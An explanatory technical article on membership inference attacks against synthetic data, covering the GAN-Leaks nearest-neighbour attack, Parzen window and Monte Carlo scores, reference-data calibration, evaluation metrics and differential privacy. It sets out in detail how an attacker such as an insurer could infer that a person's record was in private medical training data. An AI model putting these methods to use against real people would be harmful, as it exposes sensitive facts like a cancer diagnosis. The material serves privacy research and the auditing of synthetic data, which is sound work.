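# Nearest-neighbour membership inference against synthetic data: GAN-Leaks, Parzen window scores and calibration with reference data

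## The membership question and what the attacker has

Nearest-neighbour membership inference is a privacy attack on synthetic data. The attacker has one person's real record and a published set of synthetic records, and wants to know whether the real record was in the private data used to produce the synthetic ones. The attacker finds the synthetic record closest to the real one and treats a very small distance between them as a sign that the real record was in the private data.

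The artificial records come from a generative model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of a dataset and produces new records with much the same patterns. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, describe two stages. Training adjusts the model's parameters until they represent the probability distribution behind a set of individuals' records. Anyone with access to the model can then sample from it repeatedly, producing a new synthetic dataset each time. Government projects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have used the technique to release census data, and the European Commission has tried it on cancer patients' records.

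A synthetic dataset can reveal information about real people even though none of its rows belongs to a real person, because a generative model can memorise details of its training records and put near-copies of them into its output. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it a common and dangerous misconception that synthetic data are private by nature. Health Data Insight, for example, makes the Simulacrum, a synthetic dataset that imitates cancer records held by NHS England and that anyone can download. It states that the dataset cannot identify a real person because it contains no real patient information. That reasoning may hold for the Simulacrum, but it does not hold for generative models in general.

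### Why membership can be sensitive

The usual example is an insurer that obtains a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset and tests an applicant's record against it (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*). If the record was in the training data, the applicant probably has cancer. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2019) gives the case of a face generator trained on pictures of criminals, where membership reveals a criminal history. In both cases every member shares the sensitive fact, so the attacker can infer it from membership alone.

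In this example, the insurer must already know the applicant's values in the columns it compares. If those columns include the tumour diagnosis, the insurer learns nothing more from membership.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), which covers attacks on predictive models, raises a further objection. Unless the training data cover a whole population, the matching record might belong to someone else with the same values, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data do cover the whole population, everyone is a member and there is nothing to infer. Identical records are not rare even in detailed data. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020), which set out the nearest-neighbour attack, used intensive-care records with 1,071 yes-or-no columns each, and filtering out repeats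 left 41,307 records from 46,520 patients. Still, a probability of membership may be enough for an insurer that only wants to price a policy.

Regulators can use the same inference to show that a company trained a model on data it had no right to use. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau, 2019) defines a separate task for them, in which the regulator sees two sets of records and decides which one came from the training data. This is easier than judging a single record because weak evidence adds up over a set.

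### The membership game

Researchers measure an attack by playing it as a game in which they know the answers.

1. The experimenter draws real records from a population and splits them. One part becomes the training data, and its records are the members. Records from the other part are the non-members.
2. The experimenter trains a generator on the members alone and draws a synthetic set from it.
3. The attacker receives the synthetic set and 2M query records, M of them members and M non-members, without labels.
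4. For each query record x the attacker computes a score f(x) that ought to be higher for members. In the nearest-neighbour attack the score is minus the nearest-synthetic distance.
5. The attacker guesses "member" wherever f(x) exceeds a threshold γ.
6. The experimenter compares the guesses with the truth.

Hilprecht and colleagues set no threshold and let the attacker label the M highest-scoring records as members, which assumes that the attacker knows how many members there are. They concede that the even mix of members and non-members may favour the attacker. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which concerns classifiers, the attacker gets one record at a time, and a coin flip decides whether it is a member or a non-member.

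The mix of members and non-members also determines how to read a result. Hayes and colleagues trained on a random 10% of their face images and asked the attacker to identify which images those were. Random guessing would get 10% of its picks right, so the 40% that one of their attacks reached is well above chance. If half the images had been members, 40% would have been below chance.

### Overfitting as the source of the signal

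Members and non-members come from the same population. If a generator learned only what is true of that population, its synthetic records would be as close to non-members as to members on average, and no score could do better than guessing. The attack therefore depends on overfitting, in which the generator also learns details specific to its training records.

*Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this failure. A generator may memorise a patient's record and produce a near copy of it. Or it may place too many synthetic records in a region where training patients happen to cluster, without copying any of them. The distance to the nearest synthetic record responds most directly to memorisation.

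Overfitting is harder to see in a generator than in a classifier. An attacker can check whether a classifier's confidence on the query record is suspiciously high, but a generator outputs only synthetic records, with no score for the query record. Hayes and colleagues therefore expected generators to be harder to attack. A generator can also fail to reproduce whole groups of its training records. A member from such a group will be far from its nearest synthetic record, so the attack will miss it.

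Chen and colleagues found that their attack weakened as the training set grew, and attributed this to a shift from memorisation to generalisation. But a model that generalises well on average can still expose some people in its training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite work suggesting that a model sometimes has to memorise outliers to be highly useful.

### Levels of access

Chen and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker can access, with generative adversarial networks (GANs) in mind. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers, called the latent code, into a record. The discriminator estimates whether a record is real or generated, and developers normally discard it after training.

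| Level | What the attacker has | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Full black-box | Generated records only | A publisher releases a synthetic set |
| Partial black-box | Generated records and control of the latent code | A service lets users steer the output, as in face editing |
| White-box generator | The generator's parameters | Researchers publish a trained generator |
| Full model | Generator and discriminator | Developers publish everything so that others can continue the training |

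The nearest-neighbour attack needs only the first level. Further access lets the attacker search for the closest record the generator could produce, whereas a full black-box attack is limited to records the generator has already produced. *Synth-MIA* and some other papers call the first level "no-box", because some papers use "black-box" for an attacker who also knows the type of generator.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, argue that an attacker with this little access is the case to worry about, since a publisher can defeat attacks that rely on the model's details by keeping those details secret. Ganev and De Cristofaro reply, in effect, that the market has changed. Until about 2022 vendors typically produced one synthetic dataset and discarded the model, but many products now let customers query the model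 and generate as much data as they like. This also helps a full black-box attack, because a larger synthetic set is more likely to contain a close match. Chen and colleagues assumed the attacker had only about as many synthetic records as there were training records.

Limited access restricts how well the attack can work. *Finding Connections* (2026), which studies synthetic data spread over several linked tables, notes that success then depends directly on how far the released records over-represent or memorise individuals.

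### The reference set

A small distance to the nearest synthetic record is ambiguous evidence of membership. A 70-year-old with a common tumour and a common treatment will have close neighbours in any decent synthetic cancer dataset, whether or not their record was in the training data. To tell an ordinary record from a memorised one, the attacker needs some idea of what real data look like. Many attacks therefore assume the attacker has a reference set of real records from the same or a similar population that the publisher did not use for training. The attacker uses this set to correct the score, a step called calibration.

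van Breugel and colleagues defend the assumption from the publisher's side. A hospital controls its own data, but it cannot stop anyone from acquiring similar data elsewhere. They advise a cautious publisher to assume that the attacker has a large reference set, because this gives an informal upper bound on the risk. *Synth-MIA* lists likely origins: public sources, purchased data, or the insurer's own files. The reference records need not even be real, since an artificial set built from published histograms can also improve an attack.

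Calibration depends heavily on how similar the reference data is to the members' data. An insurer whose files hold mostly healthy applicants would learn from them how cancer patients differ from other people, not which cancer patients the hospital included. Most experiments draw the reference set from the same source as the members, but an outsider would rarely have such data. Chen and colleagues were stricter in their black-box attacks on generators of celebrity faces, where they trained the reference generator on a different collection of face photographs.

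### Scoring the guesses

At a threshold γ, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. A looser threshold raises both. The area under the curve of TPR against FPR (AUC) summarises all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random member is scored as more likely to be a member than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

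Suppose an attacker measures nearest-synthetic distances for four members and four non-members, in two separate games.

| | Members' distances | Non-members' distances | AUC | Members found with no false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.625 | 1 of 4 |
| Game 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.625 | 0 of 4 |

The AUC is 10/16 in both games, because the member is closer to the synthetic set in 10 of the 16 pairs of one member and one non-member. In game 1 the attacker can identify one member with no false positives, but in game 2 they cannot, because the closest record belongs to a non-member.

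Carlini and colleagues argue for reporting TPR at low FPR because an attack can beat chance on average without reliably identifying any members. They tested a simple, well-known attack on an image classifier, which guesses "member" when the classifier's error is low. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right 60% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1% it found no members, and of the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were. An attack that identifies a handful of patients with certainty is a worse breach than one that does slightly better than chance on everyone, but AUC can rank the second attack higher. A stable estimate of TPR at low FPR takes many thousands of records, since with 1,000 non-members an FPR of 0.1% is a single false accusation.

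Outside the laboratory members are usually rare, and this hurts the attacker further. Jebreel and colleagues use a formula for precision, the share of accusations that are correct, when a fraction p of the candidates are members:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If an attack has a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 1%, 91% of its accusations are correct in the balanced game. That figure falls to 53% if one candidate in ten is a member, and to 9% if one in a hundred is. The review requires a precision of at least 95% with p at 10%, which means the TPR must be 171 times the FPR. This is a demanding standard for a privacy threat, but Carlini and colleagues would count the reliable exposure of even a few people as a success for the attacker. By either standard, a middling AUC is weak evidence of danger to any particular person.

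### Differential privacy

The main formal defence is differential privacy, a guarantee that the output of a procedure will be nearly as likely whether or not any one person's record was in the input. A randomised procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual means is random noise, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns that badly applied noise can either jeopardise privacy or make the data less useful.

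The definition of differential privacy implies that, for a given record, an attacker's TPR is at most e^ε times the FPR, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker at an FPR of 0.1% finds at most 0.27% of members. Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below one strong and values below ten reasonable. At ε = 10, though, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the bound rules out nothing at the same FPR. Only tests against actual attacks can show whether there is any protection in that case.

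### The first attacks, 2017 to 2020

Hayes and colleagues described the first membership attacks on generative models in a paper circulated in 2017 and published in a journal in 2019. Their black-box attack trains a second GAN on the target's synthetic records and uses the new discriminator's output as the membership score. They also tried averaging each real record's distance to many synthetic records and labelling those with the smallest averages as members, but this did no better than guessing. An average is a poor detector of copying because one near-copy among thousands of synthetic records barely changes it.

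The Monte Carlo attack, which Hilprecht and colleagues described in June 2019, counts only the synthetic records within a small radius of the query record. The attacker has to choose that radius. Chen and colleagues released GAN-Leaks in September 2019 and presented it at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in November 2020. Their full black-box attack needs no radius and uses only the distance from the query record to the closest synthetic record.

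## Theory: from a density estimate to the nearest synthetic record

Chen and colleagues justify their attack as a shortcut for estimating a density. They assume that a record is more likely to be a member if the generator often produces records like it. They estimate this frequency from the synthetic set, then keep only the closest synthetic record's contribution to the estimate.

### Membership and density

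An ideal attacker would compute the probability that the query record x was in the training data, given the generator, and guess "member" whenever that probability was at least one half. Nobody can compute it directly. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that it is proportional to the generator's density at x:

P(member | x) ∝ p_G(x)

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it is high where synthetic records are close together and low where they are sparse. The reasoning behind the attack is that training pushes the generator's distribution towards that of the training data, so a record x that the generator is likely to produce is more likely to have been in the training data.

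The proportionality cannot be literally true, because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. It also ignores how many of the candidates are members. But the attack only needs density to rank members above non-members more often than chance would. Even that can fail, because an ordinary patient's record lies in a dense region whether or not the hospital used it. Density-ratio attacks try to address this problem.

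### The Parzen window estimate

A GAN provides no formula for p_G(x), so the attacker must estimate it from the synthetic set. A Parzen window estimate places a small bump, called a kernel, on each synthetic record and averages their heights at x. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes the usual version, in which the kernels are Gaussian and the estimate is a mixture of Gaussians.

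For synthetic records g₁, …, g_k, Chen and colleagues use the kernel exp(−L), where L(x, gᵢ) is a distance between the query record and a synthetic record:

p̂(x) = (1/k) · [exp(−L(x, g₁)) + … + exp(−L(x, g_k))]

A synthetic record identical to x contributes 1/k, the most any single record can. The contribution shrinks exponentially with distance, to 37% of that maximum at L = 1 and to 0.005% at L = 10.

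This formula averages kernel values, so a few close records can dominate the score however far away the rest are. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) repeats the formula but misleadingly describes it as a score based on the query record's average distance to the synthetic data.

### Keeping only the nearest record

Suppose the synthetic set has four records, at L = 0.1, 1.5, 4 and 9 from the query record. Their kernel values are 0.905, 0.223, 0.018 and 0.0001. The sum is 1.146, so the full estimate is 1.146/4, or about 0.287. The nearest record alone gives 0.905/4, or 0.226, which is 79% of the full estimate.

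Chen and colleagues keep only this largest term. Every term is positive, so dropping the others can only lower the estimate, and the nearest term is therefore a lower bound. There is an upper bound too, because no term exceeds the largest one. Writing L_min for the nearest-synthetic distance,

exp(−L_min)/k ≤ p̂(x) ≤ exp(−L_min)

or, after taking logarithms and reversing the signs,

L_min ≤ −log p̂(x) ≤ L_min + log k

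Chen and colleagues used 20,000 synthetic records, for which log k is about 9.9. If two query records' distances to their nearest synthetic records differ by more than 9.9, the full estimate always ranks them in the same order as the nearest distance does. If the difference is smaller, the two rankings may disagree.

Chen and colleagues report almost no difference when they include more terms. This is probably because distances between images are so large. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If the squared difference from the closest synthetic image averages 0.1 per value, L is about 1,229. For a synthetic image only 1% further away, L is 12.3 larger, so its weight is about 1/200,000 of the nearest image's. Even if all the other 20,000 images were at that distance, together they would add less than 10% to the estimate. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds a kernel value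 of exp(−1,229) to zero, so it is easier to work with the distance itself.

The attack's score is then −L_min. The factor 1/k is the same for every query record, and exp(−L) always falls as L rises, so dropping both leaves the ranking of query records unchanged.

### The hidden bandwidth

The kernel's width, or bandwidth, determines how far each synthetic record's influence reaches. A Gaussian kernel has the form exp(−‖x − g‖²/2h²), where ‖x − g‖ is the straight-line distance and h is the bandwidth. If L is the square of that distance, exp(−L) is a Gaussian kernel with h fixed at 1/√2, or about 0.71, without the constant needed to make the estimate a true density. Chen and colleagues do not tune the bandwidth, although *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) states that it has to be tuned, for instance by choosing the value that gives a separate validation set the highest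 likelihood.

Fixing the bandwidth in this way makes the full estimate depend on the units of measurement. If the attacker stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every L grows by a factor of 65,025, which has the same effect as a bandwidth 255 times narrower. The nearest record does not change, and neither does the ranking of query records by nearest distance.

The example below keeps record A from the earlier calculation and adds a second query record, B, which has four fairly close synthetic neighbours but no near-copy.

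| | Record A | Record B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of L | 0.1, 1.5, 4, 9 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | |
| Nearest term alone | 0.226 | 0.185 | A |
| Full estimate, kernel exp(−L) | 0.287 | 0.642 | B |
| Full estimate, kernel exp(−10L) | 0.092 | 0.019 | A |
| Average of L | 3.65 | 0.45 | B |

The full estimate ranks B above A with the wider kernel because many synthetic records lie near B, but it ranks A higher with the narrower kernel because only very close synthetic records count. As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, the full estimate ranks records by their distance to the nearest synthetic record, except when two records tie on that distance.

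As the bandwidth grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by average distance. If L is the squared Euclidean distance, its average over the synthetic set equals the squared distance from x to the mean of the synthetic set, plus a constant. This score measures only how unusual the query record is, not whether the synthetic set contains a copy of it. This helps explain why Hayes and colleagues did no better than random guessing with average distances.

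Bandwidth may also explain an apparent conflict between two results. Hilprecht and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel density estimate did no better than guessing as a membership score, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the full sum worked about as well as the nearest term. A wide kernel would behave like an average distance, while exp(−L) on raw image distances is an extremely narrow kernel. Tuning the bandwidth could even weaken the attack. A bandwidth that gives unseen real records a high likelihood has to smooth over the gaps between synthetic records, which also smooths away the sharp peaks that near-copies produce.

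### The Monte Carlo scores

The Monte Carlo attack of Hilprecht and colleagues estimates the probability that a new synthetic record will fall inside a ball of radius ε around x. The first of its two scores is the share of the synthetic set inside the ball:

f_count(x) = (number of synthetic records with d(x, gᵢ) ≤ ε) / k

Here d is a distance. If 30 of a million synthetic records fall inside the ball, the score is 0.00003. The method gets its name from Monte Carlo integration, which estimates a probability by drawing many samples and counting.

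The second score also takes account of how close the records inside the ball are:

f_log(x) = −(1/k) · (sum of log d(x, gᵢ) over the synthetic records with d(x, gᵢ) ≤ ε)

A record at distance 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum before the division by k, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Hilprecht and colleagues take the logarithm so that a few extreme distances do not dominate, and add a tiny constant to the distance to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The formula works as intended only if distances inside the ball are below 1. A lone synthetic record at distance 2 would contribute −0.69, giving the query record a lower score than an empty ball would. An attacker can prevent this by rescaling the distances. The two scores performed about equally well in the experiments, so ignoring distant records seems to matter more than measuring the close ones exactly.

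Both scores are closely related to the Parzen window estimate. Apart from a constant for the ball's volume, the count is a Parzen window estimate with a flat kernel, which has the same height everywhere inside the ball and is zero outside. Hilprecht and colleagues describe kernel density estimation as a special case of their log-distance score, in which the distance is defined so that −log d equals the kernel value, up to a constant, and ε is large enough to include every synthetic record. Because the Gaussian version performed poorly, they concluded that the choice of distance is crucial.

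### Choosing the radius

If ε is too small, every ball is empty and all query records score zero. If it is too large, the count measures the density of the wider region. Hilprecht and colleagues give two rules for choosing ε.

The percentile rule sets ε at a low percentile, such as 0.1%, of the distances between every query record and every synthetic record. The experiments used 200 query records and usually a million synthetic ones, which gives 200 million distances. At 0.1%, 200,000 pairs are within ε of each other, an average of 1,000 synthetic records per query record, which is a lot for a method meant to detect near-copies.

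The median rule sets ε to the median distance between a query record and its nearest synthetic record. Half of the balls are then empty, so the radius is usually much smaller. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a percentile, and the rule generally gave better results.

The median rule also turns the Monte Carlo attack into the nearest-neighbour attack. Suppose there are M members and M non-members, and the attacker labels the M highest-scoring records as members.

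1. Write rᵢ for the nearest-synthetic distance of query record i. There are 2M such values.
2. The median rule sets ε midway between the M-th and the (M+1)-th smallest of them. If those two values differ, exactly M query records have rᵢ below ε.
3. Each of these M records has at least one synthetic record in its ball, so its count is above zero. Each of the other M has an empty ball and scores exactly zero.
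4. The M highest scores therefore belong to the M records with the smallest nearest-synthetic distances.

The number of synthetic records in a ball does not affect the labels. The log-distance score gives the same labels if ε is below 1. The regulator chooses between two sets of records by picking the one that supplies more of the top M, so this choice is also the same under either attack. *Mace* (Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020), a framework for estimating membership risk, accordingly describes the Monte Carlo attack as a threshold on the distance to the closest synthetic record. It also uses the plain nearest-synthetic distance as a score of its own.

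The equivalence holds only if both attacks use the same distance and the same synthetic set. Ties can also break it, and they are common in tables of yes-or-no columns. If several query records share the median distance, more than M query records may have a non-empty ball, and the counts then determine which are labelled members.

The two attacks are equivalent in the labels they assign, but not in AUC. The count gives half of the query records a score of zero, whereas the nearest distance ranks all of them. In game 1 of the earlier scoring example, two members and two non-members fall below the median distance of 0.55, so the attacker's labels are right half the time. Ranking by distance still gives an AUC of 0.625. When Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks by AUC, they also used different distances for them and calibrated only their own, so the gap between the results does not show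 that the nearest distance is better than a count.

The median rule also needs a batch of query records, half of them members. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, treat knowledge of the number of members as extra information and class attacks that use it as a separate kind. An insurer with a single applicant has no batch to take a median from. The distance to the nearest synthetic record can rank records without a radius, but to decide whether one applicant is a member, the insurer still has to choose a distance threshold, which is much the same problem as choosing ε.

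### What counts as close

The attack can detect a copy only if the distance function assigns it a small distance from the original. For images, the simplest choice is the squared Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is sensitive to changes people hardly notice, such as moving a face sideways by one pixel.

Chen and colleagues define a distance with three weighted parts:

L = λ₁ · (squared pixel distance) + λ₂ · LPIPS + λ₃ · (penalty on the latent code)

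LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from two images, so it responds to visible detail more than to individual pixels. The penalty applies when the attacker searches for a latent code that reproduces the query record, and it discourages codes that the generator would rarely receive. A full black-box attack has no such search, so λ₃ is zero. LPIPS does not apply to medical or location data, so λ₂ is zero there. Chen and colleagues also set λ₂ to zero for their full black-box attacks on face images, which used only the squared pixel distance. This may have made little difference, since the combined distance improved the AUC of their white-box attacks by at most 0.01 over pixels alone.

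Hilprecht and colleagues reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers before measuring the straight-line distance. Their most successful method was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which images vary most. For handwritten digits, it reduced the 784 values of a 28 × 28 pixel image to 40 components. They computed the components from images that were neither members nor non-members, so the choice of training data could not influence the distance. They also tried histograms of edge directions, which gave weaker results on the digits, and histograms of colour. A colour histogram discards all information about position, so two different pictures with the same colours would count as identical.

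Tables present another problem because they mix numbers with categories. An attacker who changes an age column from years to months multiplies its differences by 12, which can change which synthetic record is nearest. In the *Synth-MIA* benchmark, Ward and colleagues scale the numerical columns and one-hot encode the categorical ones, giving each category its own yes-or-no column. Two records with different marital statuses then differ by 1 in two columns, which adds 2 to the squared distance. If numerical columns run from 0 to 1, the largest possible difference in age adds only 1, so a difference in marital status counts for more than any difference in age.

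Ward and colleagues number the categories instead when they use kernel density estimates, because this helps the estimator converge. But numbering also imposes an arbitrary order, so category 1 is further from category 5 than from category 2. They fit their encoders to the synthetic or reference data, because an encoder fitted to the training data would give the attacker information that an outsider lacks.

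*Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (Pathak, Basak and Jana, 2026) uses Gower's distance. This adds up the absolute differences in the numerical columns, each normally divided by the column's range, and adds 1 for each categorical column that doesn't match. Every column then has the same maximum influence, so a match on a rare diagnosis counts the same as a match on sex, even though it is much better evidence of copying.

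### The number of synthetic records

A larger synthetic set can only reduce the nearest-synthetic distance, for members and non-members alike. It helps the attacker if members' distances fall more. If a new synthetic record has a probability q of landing very close to the query record, the chance that at least one of k records does so is

1 − (1 − q)^k ≈ 1 − exp(−kq)

Suppose a generator produces a near-copy of one patient's record once in every 100,000 draws. A synthetic set of 20,000 records has an 18% chance of containing such a copy, and a set of a million almost certainly contains one. The generator has memorised the patient equally well in both cases, but an attacker with the smaller set will usually miss the memorisation. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* notes a similar weakness in Parzen window estimates, which depend on how the samples were collected as well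 as on the model. The estimates are too low if the sampling procedure explores the model's output poorly.

Chen and colleagues found that their estimate was more sensitive to k than to the number of terms in the sum. The AUC of the calibrated attack against a generator of celebrity faces still rose only from 0.51 with 64 synthetic images to 0.54 with 20,000 and 0.55 with 100,000. Xu and colleagues also found that risk increased with k when they released between 10 and 100,000 synthetic images of skin lesions. Ward and colleagues compared synthetic sets one, two and three times the size of the training set and found statistically significant but small differences, as one would expect over such a narrow range.

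An attack with a smaller radius needs more synthetic records to reach its best accuracy, because fewer of them land in the ball. In Hilprecht and colleagues' attacks on a generator of handwritten digits, a ball set at the 10% percentile reached its best accuracy with 3,000 synthetic records, and one at 1% stopped improving at about 10,000. At 0.1%, accuracy was still rising at a million. With the median rule, the attack labelled about 60% of individual records correctly using a million synthetic records, and ten million did no better. Computation is not much of an obstacle at this scale, since an attack with a million records took about seven minutes on a machine rented at $0.90 an hour, or roughly ten cents in total.

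### Many dimensions

Density estimation becomes much harder as the number of columns or pixels grows. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) fits a Gaussian distribution to image patches of 6 × 6 pixels, draws samples from it and compares the Parzen window estimate with the known true log-likelihood. Even for patches this small, getting close to the true value would take an infeasible number of samples. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, annealed importance sampling was about a hundred times more accurate than kernel density estimation. But that method works through the generator's latent code, which a full black-box attacker cannot control.

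The attack can still work with an inaccurate density estimate, because it needs only the order of the query records. The 2015 note warns that the order can also be wrong, because Parzen window estimates have ranked generative models differently from other estimates. However, that evidence comes from ranking models, whereas an attacker ranks records under a single model.

If the generator's density is smooth and the data have D independent dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest of k synthetic records shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/D). Halving that distance takes 2^D times as many records: about a thousand times as many for 10 dimensions, and 69 billion times as many for the 36 dimensions of a 6 × 6 patch. Beyond a few dimensions, a larger synthetic set hardly brings the nearest record closer unless the generator is copying.

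Distances also become more alike as the number of columns grows. If records have D independent columns, each normally distributed with variance 1, the squared distance between two random records averages 2D, with a standard deviation of √(8D). The standard deviation is 45% of the average for 10 columns but 4.5% for 1,000. Most synthetic records are then at nearly the same distance from the query record, and chance differences in hundreds of columns largely determine which is the nearest. If the generator has reproduced a member's values slightly too closely in a handful of columns, the differences in the other columns hide the effect.

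A near-copy of the whole record remains easy to detect in many dimensions, and may even stand out more, because unrelated records rarely come close by chance. High dimension mainly hides weaker overfitting, in which synthetic records shift towards the training data without copying any of it.

Real data usually have fewer effective dimensions than columns because the columns are related. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, so 40 principal components can stand in for 784 pixels. Similarly, most patients have few of the possible diagnoses. But such sparse records can also match by chance, as the repeats in the intensive-care data show, so even a distance of zero in that data would not prove that the generator had copied a particular patient.

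### From a distance to a probability

The score exp(−L_min) lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability of membership, since its value depends on the units of L. Pathak and colleagues obtain a probability by applying kernel density estimation to the distances instead of to the records. They collect the nearest-synthetic distances of known members and known non-members and fit a density to each group, a(r) for members and b(r) for non-members. With equal numbers of each, Bayes' theorem gives

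P(member | r) = a(r) / (a(r) + b(r))

for a query record whose nearest-synthetic distance is r. The densities have only one dimension however many columns the table has, so they are much easier to estimate. Information that the nearest distance has already lost does not come back, however.

If members are three times as common as non-members at a given distance in the balanced data, the formula gives a membership probability of 75%. Xu and colleagues generalise the formula to any share p of members among the candidates by replacing a(r) with p·a(r) and b(r) with (1 − p)·b(r). If one candidate in ten is a member, the probability at the same distance is 25%.

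The method requires knowing who the members are, so it suits a data holder checking a synthetic set before release. For an outsider who lacks that knowledge, Pathak and colleagues propose splitting a set of real records by their distance to the nearest synthetic record. The attacker treats records closer than some threshold as members and the rest as non-members, then fits the two densities as before. The resulting probability falls steadily as the distance grows, so it ranks query records in the same order as the distance itself and has the same AUC. It can change the cutoff the attacker uses to separate members from non-members. Because the attacker assumed that close records are members, a probability of 90% does not mean that nine in ten such records are members.

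## Theory: subtracting the distance to reference data

Chen and colleagues noticed that some records are harder than others for any generator to reproduce, whether or not it was trained on them, so a query record's distance to the synthetic set depends on the record itself as well as on its membership. They correct for this by training a reference generator on other data and subtracting the record's distance to that generator's closest output from its distance to the attacked generator's closest output.

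### Easy and hard records

A simple, typical record resembles many others, so almost any generator trained on similar data will produce something close to it. A complex record has more details that a generator can get wrong. When attacks on generated faces used the raw distance, the non-members they classified as members had simple appearances, and the members they missed had complicated ones.

The nearest-synthetic distance is therefore roughly a sum of three things:

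distance = difficulty of the record − effect of membership + chance

Suppose difficulty is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.5, training on a record brings the synthetic set 0.1 closer to it, and there is no random variation. The attack's AUC is then only 0.54, because the distance depends mostly on difficulty, and members are no easier on average than non-members. An attacker who knew each record's difficulty could subtract it from the distance and separate the two groups perfectly.

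### The calibrated score

The reference generator supplies an estimate of that difficulty. Write g_v(x) for the output closest to x from the attacked generator, usually called the victim, and g_r(x) for the closest output from the reference generator. The calibrated distance is

L_cal(x) = L(x, g_v(x)) − L(x, g_r(x))

A low L_cal suggests membership, so the calibrated score is −L_cal. In this example, A is a non-member with common characteristics and B is a member with rare ones.

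| Record | Distance to victim's output | Distance to reference output | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common non-member | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| B, rare member | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

The raw score ranks A as the more likely member because A is closer to the synthetic data. The calibrated score ranks B first because the synthetic data, though still far from B, is much closer to it than we would expect from a generator that was not trained on B.

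The subtraction favours rare records in another way. A distance cannot be negative, so a record's calibrated score cannot exceed its distance to the reference output. Even if the victim had produced an exact copy of a common record whose reference distance was 0.2, the record would score only 0.2, well below B's 1.5.

Calibration can also make an attack worse, because the reference distance has its own random error. If the two distances have equal variance across records, subtracting one from the other reduces the variance when their correlation is above 0.5 and increases it when the correlation is lower. Chen and colleagues report that calibration improved every attack, but their tables include a few ties and two slight drops. Both drops were for white-box attacks on a generator trained on very few patients.

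### The proof of Theorem 5.1

Chen and colleagues justify the subtraction with a theorem that the probability of membership is approximately σ(−L_cal). Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. A's score of 0 corresponds to a membership probability of 50%, and B's score of 1.5 to 82%.

θ denotes a generator's parameters, θ_v denotes the victim's, and l(x, θ) is the distance from x to the closest output of the generator with parameters θ. The proof has six steps.

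1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is a member are the prior odds multiplied by

   P(θ_v | x was in the training data) / P(θ_v | x was not)

   Both probabilities also take as given which of the other records are members.

2. Chen and colleagues assume that training produces parameters θ with a probability that falls exponentially with the total loss on the members x_j:

   P(θ | members) ∝ exp(−[l(x₁, θ) + l(x₂, θ) + …])

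This follows if the records are independent, so that their densities multiply, and if all values of θ are equally likely before training. The derivation also replaces the density with exp(−l), as in the nearest-record version of the Parzen window estimate.

3. The total loss includes x if x is a member and leaves it out otherwise. All the other records' terms cancel, and the ratio in step 1 becomes

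   exp(−l(x, θ_v)) / E[exp(−l(x, θ′))]

   where E is an average over generators θ′ trained on the other members but not on x.

4. Taking logarithms gives

   log odds = log prior odds − l(x, θ_v) + c(x), with c(x) = −log E[exp(−l(x, θ′))]

   With equal numbers of members and non-members, the log prior odds are zero.

5. The correction c(x) lies between two simpler quantities:

   minimum of l(x, θ′) ≤ c(x) ≤ average of l(x, θ′)

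The upper bound follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that −log of an average is at most the average of −log. The lower bound holds because the average of exp(−l) is at most the largest value of exp(−l).

6. If nearly all the plausible generators θ′ give about the same distance, any one of them will do. Chen and colleagues therefore replace c(x) with l(x, θ_r), the distance for a single reference generator, which gives −L_cal as the log odds.

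The correction c(x) measures the difficulty of the record by how close generators get to x without having trained on it. By the proof, the attacker should therefore subtract the whole reference distance, not a fraction of it.

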